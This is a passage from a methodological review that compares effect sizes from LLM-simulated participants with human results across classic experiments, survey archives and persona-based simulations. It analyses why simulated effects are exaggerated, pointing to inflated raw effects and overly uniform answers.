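The companion paper also reports that in half of the comparisons where the human data favoured an effect in one direction, the simulated data favoured no effect or the opposite effect. In the framing experiment, for instance, the simulated participants in most agent designs preferred the safe option under both wordings, whereas people's preference reverses when the wording changes.

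Of the effects in the human direction, 54% were off by more than a factor of two, so only about a quarter of the simulated results had both the right direction and roughly the right size (half of 46% is 23%). This estimate is rough because the 54% leaves out human effects close to zero. With the original sample sizes, even a perfect simulation would sometimes fail to produce a clear effect by chance, so some misses are unavoidable.

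Two of the experiments show how simulated effects can end up poorly ordered. In the original studies, Knobe's effect and the gap in comfort with drinking were about equally large, with *d* values of roughly 1.5 and 1.3. In the simulations, Knobe's effect grew from 59 to about 96 percentage points, while the gap in comfort shrank from 1.71 to 0.63 scale points. Two human effects of similar size became a very large one and a small one. Enough pairs like this will both widen the spread of simulated effects and lower their correlation with the human effects.

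The scores for agreement on existence show a similar split, with individual tests clustering near 0 and near 1 and few in between. Models evidently tend either to reproduce a human effect clearly or to miss it almost completely. If they blurred every effect a little, many scores would fall in the middle.

The score itself causes part of the split, because a Bayes factor of 20 already gives a probability of 0.95 and a factor of 1/20 gives 0.05. Nearly unanimous answers add to the split by making almost any difference between conditions look overwhelming. But neither can make a result that matches the human one count as a miss. Overall agreement ranged from 0.359 to 0.589 across the forty agent designs, while simulated replications of the human studies averaged 0.848.

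### Could the comparison itself be at fault?

A sceptic could blame the way Liu and colleagues convert *t* tests, *F* tests, correlations and tables of yes/no answers to Cohen's *d*, each with its own formula. The resulting numbers don't all mean the same thing. The denominator is the standard deviation of the ratings when people in two separate groups each give one rating, but the standard deviation of the differences between ratings when each person gives two, as in the drinking study.

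Yes/no answers cause a bigger problem, because the formula uses the odds ratio, which can become infinite. If 37 of 39 simulated participants call the chairman's harm intentional and none of 39 call the help intentional, calculating the odds ratio requires dividing by zero. The common remedy of adding 0.5 to each cell of the table gives a *d* of about 3.9, while the formula based on the standard deviation gives 6.1 for the same answers. For Knobe's human participants, both methods give about 1.5. The choice of formula can therefore change the spread of the simulated effects while barely affecting the human ones.

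To test whether mixing formulas explains the low scores, Liu and colleagues calculated concordance separately for each type of test. It ranged from 0.11 to 0.16 in *HumanStudy-Bench* and, with the companion paper's stricter scoring, from 0.06 for *F* tests to 0.22 for *t* tests. Concordance is thus low even among effects converted with the same formula. They also note that the Open Science Collaboration, which repeated about 100 psychology studies, put equally varied effects on one scale.

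This addresses the concern about mixing but not the one about extreme values, because a few enormous simulated effects could also lower the concordance within one type of test. A rank correlation would be much less sensitive to them. The exact spread ratio of 1.68 is therefore less reliable than the general finding of poor agreement.

### Twelve studies, mostly of students

The 43 findings come from only twelve studies, and findings within a study are related. Even if all 43 were independent, a correlation of 0.313 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.56, which is still far below 0.93. The data therefore can't show whether Claude Haiku 4.5 orders effects slightly better than the next model, or whether its true correlation on experiments like these is nearly zero or moderate. The forty agent designs don't add much certainty, because all of them are compared with the same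 human effects.

Liu and colleagues left out each study in turn and found that the overall concordance stayed between 0.160 and 0.195, so no single experiment is responsible for the result.

The age of the studies is harder to account for. They date from 1946 to 2003, and apart from Knobe's visitors to a park, the participants were mostly university students in the United States, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands. The demographic prompt doesn't give a year. A simulated student might reflect today's attitudes to drinking and differ from a Princeton student of the early 1990s for that reason alone. In that case, 0.63 could be closer to the present human gap than 1.71 is. Only a new human study could settle this. Changes in social norms probably affect the anchoring and framing effects less.

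### Original effects and later replications

The human ceiling of 0.928 rests on the assumption that the published effects are correct apart from sampling noise. Later human studies of the same phenomena often disagree with them by much more than that. The earlier version of the companion paper lists some of these later results, which mix Cohen's *d* with a similar measure for differences between proportions:

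| Experiment | Original effect | Examples from later human studies |
|---|---|---|
| Impression formation | 1.96 | 0.63, 0.74, 0.88 |
| Trust game | 1.75 | 0.27, 0.60, 2.73 |
| Framing | 1.05 | 0.31, 0.52, 0.97 |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 1.81, 2.09 |

In the original papers, the impression formation effect is twice as large as the anchoring effect, but in the later studies it is less than half as large as the anchoring effect. A simulation that reproduced the later results perfectly would therefore put these two effects in the wrong order according to the benchmark. Some of the later studies used different designs or combined many experiments, so they are not exact replacements for the original figures. Still, based on the table, human replications would probably agree with the originals less well than the imaginary ones do, and the realistic ceiling is probably below 0.928.

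The companion paper's stricter rules don't solve this problem. Liu and colleagues used the later evidence to decide which hypotheses to keep, but still compared the simulations with the original effect sizes. This is the strongest objection to the claim about order. Comparing the simulations with pooled replication effects would be fairer and might give a higher correlation.

It would not justify the simulations that found no effect or a reversed one, because later evidence supports the direction of the remaining hypotheses. Where the original effects are too large, comparing the exaggerated simulations with smaller replication effects would make them look even more exaggerated.

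### Games without money

The strategic games also differ from the originals in that simulated participants can't gain or lose money. In the original bargaining experiment, students divided $5 or $10 with a stranger, and in some conditions they kept their share. In the trust game, a player could send any part of $10, the experimenter tripled it, and the receiver decided how much to return. A simulated participant only reads about the money, so its choices are closer to a person's answers to a hypothetical question, and people can behave differently when the money is real. In the original bargaining study, people who simply decided how to divide the money offered more when the payments were hypothetical.

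In *HumanStudy-Bench*, the models did worst on the strategic games, where agreement on existence averaged 0.343, compared with 0.384 for the cognitive experiments and 0.464 for the social ones. After rescoring, the gap between the social experiments and the games was 0.18. The lack of payment may account for some of this gap, but the games also involve repeated rounds and reasoning about other players. Leaving out one study at a time can't isolate the problem, because at least three of the four games always remain. A better control would give human participants the same text, without payment, and compare the models with them.

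The lack of money can't explain the poor results in the other experiments. Agreement was also low for the cognitive experiments, most of which were originally questionnaires and change little when a model reads them as text.

### Larger models

Most of the ten models were small or inexpensive. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast come from their developers' cheaper lines, and the other six, including the fairly small Mistral Nemo, have downloadable weights. Liu and colleagues found almost no difference in agreement between proprietary and downloadable models (0.012, *p* = 1.00) and inferred that scale doesn't predict better simulation. But their proprietary models are not the large ones, so the researchers mainly compared models by how companies distribute them.

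Other evidence suggests that model size does matter. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) combined 20 data sets on human behaviour, from moral decisions to economic choices, and scored how well models reproduced them. Each doubling in model size raised scores by roughly the same amount. Letting a model do more computation before answering did not help. The best model scored 40.8 out of 100.

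*SimBench* covers a much wider range of behaviour than the twelve experiments, and a model that scores better on it does not necessarily order treatment effects better. Still, its results are a good reason not to assume that larger models would have correlations as low as 0.3.

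## Overestimated effects in large archives of experiments

Twelve experiments are too few to show how large simulated effects usually are. Two research groups have compared simulated and human effects in larger archives, one of 70 American survey experiments and the other of 156 experiments from psychology and management journals. In both archives, the simulated effects were larger on average than the human ones, but the archives differed sharply in how well the simulated effects tracked them.

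### Seventy survey experiments

In a survey experiment, people read something, such as an argument about a policy, and then answer questions. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 of these experiments, all with nationally representative samples of Americans. The original researchers had preregistered them, meaning they recorded their plans before seeing the data. The archive has 469 effects and 119,330 participants, or about 1,700 people per experiment, so its estimates of human effects are less noisy than those of a typical laboratory study.

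Ashokkumar and colleagues then replaced the participants with OpenAI's GPT-4. Each prompt described a respondent and gave the experimental text and the survey question. The model had to estimate how such a person would respond, according to Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, in a commentary on the study for The Conversation. The team averaged the answers over many prompts and took the difference between two conditions' averages as the simulated effect.

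The simulated effects correlated strongly with the human ones, and GPT-4 did about as well as pooled human forecasts. The often-cited figure of *r* = 0.85 comes from an earlier version of the archive, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues described that version in their 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. At 0.85, a linear prediction from the simulated effects accounts for 72% of the variance in the human ones, compared with about 10% in the twelve classic experiments.

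Recall of results from the training data doesn't explain GPT-4's accuracy. In the working paper, the correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in that data. In the final archive, it was also high for studies that had not been published or posted by the model's cutoff date.

According to Bickley, the simulated effects were still about twice as large as the human ones. Each simulated effect is a difference between average answers, so the raw effects are exaggerated. Unusually uniform answers can't be the cause, because the calculation doesn't use the spread of responses. Averaging over more prompts wouldn't remove the exaggeration either, unless it came from a few odd prompts.

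Correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. They were comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters, so experts also found these effects hard to predict. For a health agency choosing among messages on one subject, the megastudies are probably a better guide than the correlation of 0.85.

### Psychology and management experiments

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, simulated 156 experiments from five leading journals. Most of the experiments ask participants to read about a situation and say how they would react. Tsinghua SEM (2025), the team's business school, announced in August that *Nature Computational Science* had published the study.

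The three models were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. They reproduced 73–81% of the main effects, which are the overall differences between conditions, but only 46–63% of the interactions. In an interaction, the size of one effect depends on another factor, as when a bonus motivates new employees more than experienced ones. The simulated effects were roughly two to three times as large as the human ones on the Fisher's *z* scale.

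An earlier text of the paper gives more detail for GPT-4 alone. It expresses the size of each effect as a correlation *r* between the condition and the outcome within one experiment. An *r* of 0 means no difference between conditions, and an *r* of 1 means that the condition fully determines the answer. (This is a measure of one effect, unlike the correlation across findings.) For 499 main effects, the results were:

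| | Original studies | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean *r* | 0.240 | 0.321 |
| Median *r* | 0.200 | 0.318 |
| Spread of effects | 0.185 | 0.417 |

GPT-4's effects were larger on average than the human effects and 2.25 times as spread out. The rank correlation between the two was 0.457. If the ordinary correlation was similar, the slope for predicting human effects from simulated ones is 0.457 ÷ 2.25, or about 0.20. That slope was 0.19 for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the twelve classic experiments, so in this respect the large archive is much more like those experiments than like the survey archive.

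Simulated effects were too large on average, but many were too small. The human *r* fell below the 95% confidence interval of the simulated one in 51.5% of cases, above it in 29.1%, and inside it in only 19.4%. With two equally large samples of people from the same population, the *r* from one would fall inside the other's interval about 83% of the time, since both estimates contain chance error.

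After Cui and colleagues adjusted for differences such as the journal and the original effect size, the odds that GPT-4 reproduced a significant human effect were about a quarter as high for studies involving race or ethnicity as for other studies, and about half as high for studies of ethics. Simulated effects involving race were also smaller relative to the human ones, and more often in the wrong direction. Each increase of 0.1 in the human *r* raised the odds that GPT-4 got the direction right by about 60%.

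### Fisher's z and the size of the exaggeration

Fisher's *z* is a transformation of *r*. For an experiment with two equally large groups, Cohen's *d* first gives *r*, and *r* then gives *z*:

*r* = *d* ÷ √(*d*² + 4)

*z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Researchers prefer *z* when they combine studies because its standard error is about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* participants, whether the effect is weak or strong, while the standard error of *r* shrinks as *r* approaches 1. For small effects *z* and *r* are nearly equal, but *r* can't go above 1 and *z* has no upper limit.

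The choice of scale makes a large difference to statements such as "two to three times as large". For Knobe's experiment on the chairman, the same answers give four different comparisons:

| | People | Simulated participants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw effect | 59 points | 96 points | 1.6 |
| Cohen's *d* | 1.5 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| *r* | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.6 |
| Fisher's *z* | 0.69 | 1.92 | 2.8 |

The change of scale from *r* to *z* probably explains part of the gap between the two versions of the paper by Cui and colleagues. In the earlier version, GPT-4's *r* averaged 1.43 times the original after they trimmed the most extreme ratios. A few very strong simulated effects can raise the average much more on the *z* scale than on the *r* scale. The later version also adds two other models, so the change of scale may not be the only cause.

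All of these measures except the raw effect depend on how much answers vary within conditions. Suppose that people show a *d* of 0.4 and that a simulation reproduces the raw effect exactly but with half the human standard deviation. The simulated *d* is then 0.8, and Fisher's *z* rises from 0.20 to 0.39. With a third of the human standard deviation, *z* would be 0.57, nearly three times the human value. So the exaggeration that Cui and colleagues report could in principle arise without any exaggeration of raw effects.

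The survey archive is therefore better evidence that models overreact to treatments, even though the main figures in the two studies look similar. Separating the two causes in the psychology and management archive would require the raw differences on each original scale and the standard deviations for people and for the models.

### Significant results where people showed none

The three models in the study by Cui and colleagues produced a significant effect in 68–83% of cases where the original study found none. In the earlier version of the paper, GPT-4 produced significant effects for 71.6% of the main effects and 57.1% of the interactions that were non-significant in the original studies.

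In the GPT-4 data, a significant simulated result is only weak evidence of a significant human one. Of the main effects, 76.7% were significant in the human data and 86.5% in the simulation. Among the effects that were not significant in the human data, 71.6% were significant in the simulation. These figures imply that about 91% of the significant human effects were also significant in the simulation, in either direction. A significant simulated result therefore raises the chance of a significant human one only from 77% to 81%. A non-significant simulated result is more informative, because it lowers that chance to about 51%.

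People and GPT-4 produced significant interactions at similar overall rates, 65.4% and 66.4%, but often not in the same cases. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4 produced a significant interaction in about 71% of the cases where people showed one and in 57% of the cases where they didn't.

Some of the extra significant results may be real effects that the human studies were too small to detect. If the true *d* is 0.2, a study with 100 people per condition has only a 29% chance of a significant result. A simulation with the correct raw effect and the same number of participants, but half the human standard deviation, would have an 81% chance. Cui and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may detect weak effects that people's more varied answers obscure, though they also warn of false positives.

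If a model responds in the same way to both conditions, the usual test will give a significant result only about 5% of the time, even if the model's answers vary less than people's. But a model will rarely give exactly the same average answer to two different texts. An incidental difference in wording may shift the answers by a tenth of a scale point, and when the answers are nearly uniform, even that shift can be significant. The result then correctly shows that the model responds differently to the two texts, but it isn't evidence that people do.

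Cui and colleagues also report that 97% of GPT-4's confidence intervals were narrower than the human ones, which they attribute to GPT-4's less varied answers. But the width of a confidence interval around *r* depends only on *r* and the sample size under the standard formula. If they used that formula, larger simulated samples may explain some of the narrow intervals, and would also have produced more significant results.

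Studies that later researchers have repeated on people offer a better test, because a failed replication is stronger evidence against an effect than one non-significant result. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) used such studies and found that models seldom reproduced the findings that had failed to replicate in people, but did reproduce some of the successful ones. This result is hard to reconcile with a general false positive rate near 70%, but it fits the view that many of the null results in the larger archive reflected small real effects.

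### Inflated human effects

Many of the human effects are probably inflated too, as in the water study, because journals prefer to publish significant results. In a small study, a modest effect reaches significance only when chance makes it look larger than it is.

Selective publication makes simulations appear to exaggerate effects less than they do. Suppose that the true *d* is 0.3 and that many teams test it with 50 people per condition. The standard error is 0.2, so an estimate has to be about 0.4 to be significant. Roughly a third of the teams get a significant estimate, and those estimates average about 0.52. If only those teams publish, a simulation that returns 0.6 appears to exaggerate the effect by 15%, although 0.6 is twice the true size.

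Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope* describes a recent project that suggests how large this inflation can be. In it, 292 researchers tested findings from 164 published studies on new or independent data. About half of the findings replicated, and the median effect fell from an *r* of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

If the original effects in the study by Cui and colleagues were inflated to the same degree, their median *r* of 0.20 would correspond to a true value of 0.08. GPT-4's median of 0.318 would then be four times the human median instead of 1.6 times. The direction of this correction is much more certain than its size, which is probably overstated because the replication project tested only positive findings, while nearly a quarter of the main effects in the GPT-4 comparison were non-significant in the original studies.

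A replication rate of 50% can also have different causes. Replication Index, a website about the reliability of published research, describes two extreme cases. In the first, most original effects are real but inflated, so the new studies often miss them. In the second, many of the original findings are false positives, and the rest are true effects that the new studies detect easily. If the first case holds, a simulation that reproduces most published findings is right about their direction and needs checking mainly for size. If the second holds, a simulation that reproduces too many of them is wrong, because some of those effects don't exist.

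In the earlier text, GPT-4 reproduced 75.4% of main effects. Cui and colleagues contrast that rate with the 36–47% that the Open Science Collaboration obtained with people, and suggest that GPT-4 detects weak effects that human replications miss. GPT-4 may instead produce effects that psychologists expect, whether or not people show them. We can't tell which explanation is right from a replication rate above the human one, because a perfect simulation would fail to reproduce original findings that were false.

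The survey archive is less exposed to this problem. Its studies were preregistered and had large samples, and some were unpublished, so researchers had less opportunity and less reason to select inflated results. The twofold exaggeration found there is probably close to the true figure for that kind of experiment.

### One experiment, three models

Hoq and Weninger gave three models the same prompts about the same political headlines, so it is easier to tell which errors come from the model.

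GPT-5.2 came closest to the human results, but even it overestimated or underestimated effects depending on which headlines the researcher compared. People rated headlines that favoured their own side 0.70 points lower than neutral headlines, and headlines that favoured the other side 1.20 points lower. GPT-5.2's ratings were 0.97 and 1.40 points lower, respectively. It therefore exaggerated both penalties but slightly underestimated the gap between them, which was 0.50 points for people and 0.43 for the model.

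Google's Gemma 2 underestimated the overall effect of the accuracy labels but overestimated how much that effect depended on political affiliation. The partial eta squared for this interaction was 0.008 for Gemma 2 and 0.002 for people. Because eta squared is on a squared scale, this fourfold difference means the interaction was about twice as large for Gemma 2 as for people.

Hoq and Weninger also calculated how far the labels shifted the average rating in 63 combinations of headline, label and political group. The correlation between simulated and human shifts was 0.861 for GPT-5.2, 0.851 for Gemma and 0.716 for Meta's small Llama 3.2. Gemma's shifts were too small despite their high correlation with the human ones. The line relating Llama's shifts to the human ones had a slope below 1, even though Llama greatly overestimated the overall label effect. Both can happen together because a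 model can raise nearly all its ratings when a label appears but vary the size of the increase too little from case to case.

### Why some correlations are high and others low

High correlations have also appeared in work that asks models for forecasts. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, had GPT-4 forecast the findings of a large experimental study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the actual effects was 0.89, about the same as the 0.87 for 119 human experts. These are the results to reconcile:

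| Comparison | Model | Task | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and colleagues, survey experiments | GPT-4 | Estimate a described person's answers | 0.85 |
| Cui and colleagues, psychology and management | GPT-4 | Simulate participants | 0.46 (rank) |
| Liu and colleagues, twelve classic experiments | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Play a participant | 0.31 |
| Lippert and colleagues, one large study | GPT-4 | Forecast the findings | 0.89 |
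| Hoq and Weninger, one headline experiment | GPT-5.2 | Give a described person's ratings | 0.86 |

The model matters, but it can't be the main reason the results from the two large archives differ, since GPT-4 has a correlation of 0.85 in one and 0.46 in the other. Ashokkumar and colleagues also obtained high correlations using prominent open-weight models.

Researchers have tested the choice of model more directly than the other possible explanations. Lippert and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, on the same forecasting task. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports tests of eleven models on nine operations-management experiments, in which the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen failed on six and the 72-billion version reproduced seven. However, *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*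 reports no substantial difference between small open models and GPT-4o. A simulation can clearly fail because the model is too weak, but using a strong model doesn't guarantee a high correlation.

A narrow range of human effects may have lowered the correlations in the megastudies, but it doesn't explain the poor result in the twelve classic experiments. The human effects in those experiments differ widely, which should have made a high correlation easier to get.

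The signs of the effects could matter more. A treatment can move attitudes up or down relative to a control, so an archive of survey experiments probably contains effects of both signs, and a simulation that distinguishes them will correlate better with the human results. In the GPT-4 data from Cui and colleagues, assuming the ordinary correlation is close to the rank correlation of 0.457, reversing the order of subtraction in a random half of the experiments would raise it to about 0.70 without changing any simulated answers.

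The correlation increases because of the averages. The mean product of human and simulated effects is their covariance plus the product of their averages, or 0.035 + 0.077 = 0.112. With random signs, both averages become zero, so the covariance becomes 0.112. Dividing this by the product of the new spreads, 0.303 and 0.526, gives a correlation of 0.70. Recalculating the survey correlation with every human effect coded as positive would show how much of the 0.85 depends on direction alone.

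The studies also measure effect size differently. The survey simulations compare average answers, whereas Liu and colleagues and Cui and colleagues use standardised effects. Standardising enlarges effects most where a model's answers vary least, so it can rank effects incorrectly even when the raw effects are in the right order. Dividing the simulated raw effects by the human standard deviation would avoid this without new simulations.

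Averaging over prompts may also help, because errors that depend on the wording of one prompt partly cancel out. Liu and colleagues scored their four prompts separately. At best, if the prompts' errors are unrelated, averaging the four would raise a correlation of 0.31 to about 0.55, and averaging twenty such prompts would raise it to about 0.83. But if all prompts share half of the error variance, averaging could not raise the correlation above about 0.42. Which case is closer to the truth would have to be tested. Hoq and Weninger obtained 0.86 with a single prompt template, so averaging isn't always necessary.

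The five comparisons in the table can't separate the effect of asking for an estimate or forecast from the choice of experiments, because none of them gives the same model the same experiments both as a participant and as a forecaster. Asking for a forecast might help because the model can consider the finding as a whole, whereas the effect from simulated participants has to be calculated from separate answers. But GPT-3.5's near-zero correlation shows that asking for a forecast isn't enough, and the headline experiment shows that a model can do well without forecasting the effect.

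The remaining explanation, the type of study, is probably an important one. Many survey experiments give people information or arguments about what they are then asked to judge, so the likely direction of the effect is often clear from the text. It is even clearer in the headline experiment, where a label calling a headline inaccurate should lower its rating. Classic experiments often use less obvious changes, such as showing an arbitrary number before asking for an estimate. Ashokkumar and colleagues' lower correlations in the megastudies show that accuracy depends on the set of experiments, but the megastudies differ from the survey archive in more than one way. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, too, nearly all the models failed on at least one study, most often an experiment on how waiting time affects purchases.

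Researchers could test this directly by running GPT-4 on the twelve classic experiments with the prompts from the survey archive, and on the survey experiments with the role-play prompts. If each set of experiments kept its original correlation, the type of study would be the main cause of the difference in correlations. The method would be the main cause if the correlations changed to match those previously found with the same prompts.

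## Too little variety among simulated people

A simulated Cohen's *d* can be too large because the treatment shifts the simulated participants' average answer too much, because their answers vary too little, or for both reasons. Researchers can separate these causes when they have individual answers from both human and simulated participants.

### How uniform answers enlarge Cohen's *d*

Suppose a message raises average trust in vaccines by 0.3 scale points for both people and simulated participants. If the standard deviation (SD) within each condition is 1 for people and 0.5 for simulated participants, *d* is 0.3 for people and 0.6 for the simulation.

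Usually the raw effect is wrong as well as the spread, and the two errors multiply:

simulated *d* ÷ human *d* = (simulated raw effect ÷ human raw effect) × (human SD ÷ simulated SD)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each error gets a share of the total:

**share due to narrow spread = ln(human SD ÷ simulated SD) ÷ ln(simulated *d* ÷ human *d*)**

With simple subtraction, each error's share would depend on which error was counted first. If the simulated raw effect in the vaccine example were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the simulated *d* would be 1.2. The two errors would be a doubled raw effect and a halved standard deviation. Whichever is counted first adds 0.3 to *d*, and the other adds 0.6. With logarithms, each error contributes ln 2, or half of the total, in either order.

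In Knobe's chairman scenario, the simulated raw effect was 1.6 times the human one, and the human standard deviation was 2.8 times the simulated one. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.48 and 1.03, so the narrower spread of simulated responses accounts for about 68% of the inflation in the standardized effect, measured on a log scale.

Narrow spread can account for more than 100% of the inflation in *d*. If a simulation produces 80% of the human raw effect with 40% of the human standard deviation, its *d* is twice the human value. Narrow spread then accounts for 132% of the inflation and the raw effect for −32%, because the smaller raw effect partly offsets the narrower spread. The calculation doesn't work if the simulated effect is zero or has the wrong sign.

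With yes/no answers, the two parts are also not separate errors, because the shares who say yes determine both the raw effect and the standard deviation. Suppose 40% of people say yes in one condition and 60% in the other, while the simulated shares are 10% and 90%. The simulated raw effect is four times the human one. The standard deviation falls from 0.49 to 0.30, but only because yes/no answers always vary little when the share is near 0% or 100%. By the formula, narrow spread accounts for 26% of the inflation, although the only error is that the simulated shares are too far apart.

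### When every answer is the same

If all simulated participants in both conditions give the same answer, the raw effect and the standard deviation are both zero, and *d* is undefined. If everyone in one condition gives one answer and everyone in the other gives another, *d* is infinite.

In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) ran 14 studies from *Many Labs 2* on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, about 1,000 times each. They couldn't carry out their planned analysis for six of the studies because at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a key question. They called this the "correct answer" effect, since the model answered questions of taste, politics and morals as if each had one right answer.

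One of the six studies asks participants to choose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star, and tests whether their preference changes when the chance of winning each prize is only 1%. The simulated participant chose the kiss in all 1,040 runs, across both conditions. Another study compares the moral views of liberals and conservatives, but the simulated participant identified as the strongest kind of conservative in 99.6% of runs and as liberal in none. Knobe's chairman study was also among the six.

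Nearly uniform answers also produced some enormous effects in the studies that remained. People tend to see a gift that is expensive for its kind, such as a fancy scarf, as more generous than one that is cheap for its kind, such as a basic coat, even if the coat costs more. This effect had a *d* of 0.78 in the human rerun and 9.25 with GPT-3.5. In the water shortage study, however, GPT-3.5's *d* was 0.11, almost the same as the 0.12 in the human rerun.

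These runs had no personal details to set them apart, so nearly all the variety had to come from the model's random choice of words. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* reports that in most studies, the effect shrank as researchers raised the temperature setting, which increases that randomness. At the two lowest temperatures, 12 effects had a *d* above 4, and the largest was 21.6. The models and questions stayed the same, so the shrinkage is fairly direct evidence that uniform answers inflate *d*.

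### Five experiments on people and their simulated counterparts

GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and most researchers give simulated participants at least some personal details. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; revised November 2026) tested how much such details help a current model.

In a 2024 study, 1,052 US adults each talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer about their life and opinions. They then completed the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes) and a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

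Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then simulated each person five times, with different information each time:

- **Demographics:** the person's political ideology, party, race, gender and age
- **Persona:** a short paragraph that the person had written about themselves
- **Surveys:** the person's other answers to the social survey and the personality questionnaire
- **Interview:** the transcript of the two-hour conversation
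- **Surveys and interview:** both of these together

The model was prompted to predict how that person had answered. Each simulated participant was in the same experimental condition as their human counterpart.

This design avoids two problems with the twelve classic experiments. The human effects come from the same people the model simulated, so changes in attitudes since the original studies don't matter. The comparison also doesn't use the published effects, so it doesn't matter whether they were inflated.

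The five experiments made these comparisons:

- **Blame:** whether people chose a task about blaming a nursing-home employee who had switched patients' medicines on purpose or by accident
- **Fairness:** how upset people expected to be about missing a bonus because of another person's choice or a coin flip
- **Conflict:** how useful people thought it was to step into a quarrel between friends, after recalling a time when they had or hadn't done so
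- **Harm for money:** how willing people were to hurt a stranger for money when the text called him only "a man" or described him as an individual
- **Power:** whether people imagining themselves as typists in a strong or weak position would offer a client a free sample

The values of Cohen's *d* were:

| | People | Demographics | Persona | Surveys | Interview | Surveys and interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
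| Blame | 0.41 | 2.52 | 1.51 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Fairness | 0.37 | 5.61 | 3.67 | 2.60 | 2.84 | 2.71 |
| Conflict | 0.90 | 7.38 | 6.87 | 5.55 | 4.70 | 5.18 |
| Harm for money | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.16 | −0.16 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Power | 0.33 | 32.37 | 1.91 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Median ratio to human *d* | | 8.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

Except in the harm experiment, where people showed almost no effect, every simulated effect was at least about twice as large as the human one. Park and colleagues also found that no simulated effect was statistically equivalent to the human one within a margin of 0.2 standard deviations.

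Richer information clearly helped. In all four experiments with a clear human effect, the model came closer to that effect with surveys and interviews than with demographics. The size of the improvement is less certain. By the median ratio, surveys and interviews removed 46% of the excess, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 73%. But the median of five ratios is the ratio from a single experiment, and the experiment can change with the information given. The 8.2 for demographics comes from the conflict experiment, and the 4.9 for surveys and interviews comes from the power experiment. Without the harm experiment, the medians are 11.7 for demographics, 6.7 for personas, 5.8 for surveys, 5.2 for interviews and 5.3 for surveys and interviews together, so adding surveys to the interview no longer lowers the median.

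### How much of the inflation comes from uniform answers

For the four experiments with clear human effects, Park and colleagues split the inflation in effect sizes, on a log scale, into a part due to narrow spread in the simulated responses and a part due to raw effects that were too large. Narrow spread accounted for 54% of the inflation when the simulated people were based on demographics, 40% with personas, 38% with surveys, 36% with interviews and 37% with both.

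These shares are easier to interpret as multipliers. If we apply each share to the summed logarithms of the four ratios, the average inflation (a geometric mean) splits as follows:

| | Inflation of *d* | From raw effects | From narrow spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 16.5 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Persona | 6.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Surveys | 4.9 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Interview | 4.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Surveys and interview | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

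The last two columns multiply to give the first, apart from rounding. On the log scale, about three-quarters of the improvement from demographics to surveys and interviews came from more varied answers, and the rest from less exaggerated raw effects. If the best-informed simulated participants had varied as much as people do, their effects would still have been about 2.6 times too large, a little worse than the twofold exaggeration of raw effects in the archive of survey experiments.

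The figure of 16.5 depends heavily on the power experiment. With demographics, all 513 simulated participants in one condition chose the same option, and only one of the 539 in the other condition did. Without that one answer, there would have been no variation within either condition, and *d* would have been infinite instead of 32.4. If two of the 539 had chosen that option, *d* would have been about 22.9. The share due to narrow spread depends less on this experiment. By a rough calculation, it would still be about half if the experiment were left out.

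Estimates of these shares from the social survey would be too low, because the simulated answers varied much more there than in the experiments. On the survey's questions, the simulated standard deviation was 0.70 times the human one with demographics and 0.87 times with surveys and interviews. If the experiments had had the same spread, it would account for only about 17% of the median inflation with demographics and 9% with surveys and interviews, compared with the actual 54% and 37%.

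The likely reason is that survey questions ask about topics the model has personal information about, such as religion and politics. In an experiment, everyone in a condition reads the same story, and someone's life history may not help much to predict how their reaction will differ from the next person's. The economic games fit this explanation, since the simulated spread was only 0.26 of the human spread when the model had demographics and 0.55 when it had surveys and interviews.

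### Why good predictions vary less than people

Some loss of variety is unavoidable when a model gives its best guess about each person. People's answers differ partly for reasons the model can infer from what it knows about them, and partly for reasons it can't, such as mood or a misread question. Best guesses reflect only the first kind. If the best possible guesses correlate at *r* with people's actual ratings within a condition, the standard deviation of the guesses is *r* times that of the ratings. With a correlation of 0.5, the guesses have half the spread, so *d* is twice as large as the human one even if the raw effect matches exactly.

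To check how much narrowing to expect, Park and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model to predict each social survey answer from a person's other answers. The spread of its predictions was 0.85 times the human spread. For simulated participants based on surveys, interviews or both, the ratio was 0.83 to 0.87, so their narrowing was about what any good predictor would show. The narrowing was clearly worse for those based on demographics (0.70) or personas (0.56).

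Claude Opus 5.5 also adds very little randomness. When Park and colleagues ran the interview-based simulation twice for 200 people, it gave the same answer both times to 96% of the survey questions, while the people themselves repeated 80% of their answers after two weeks.

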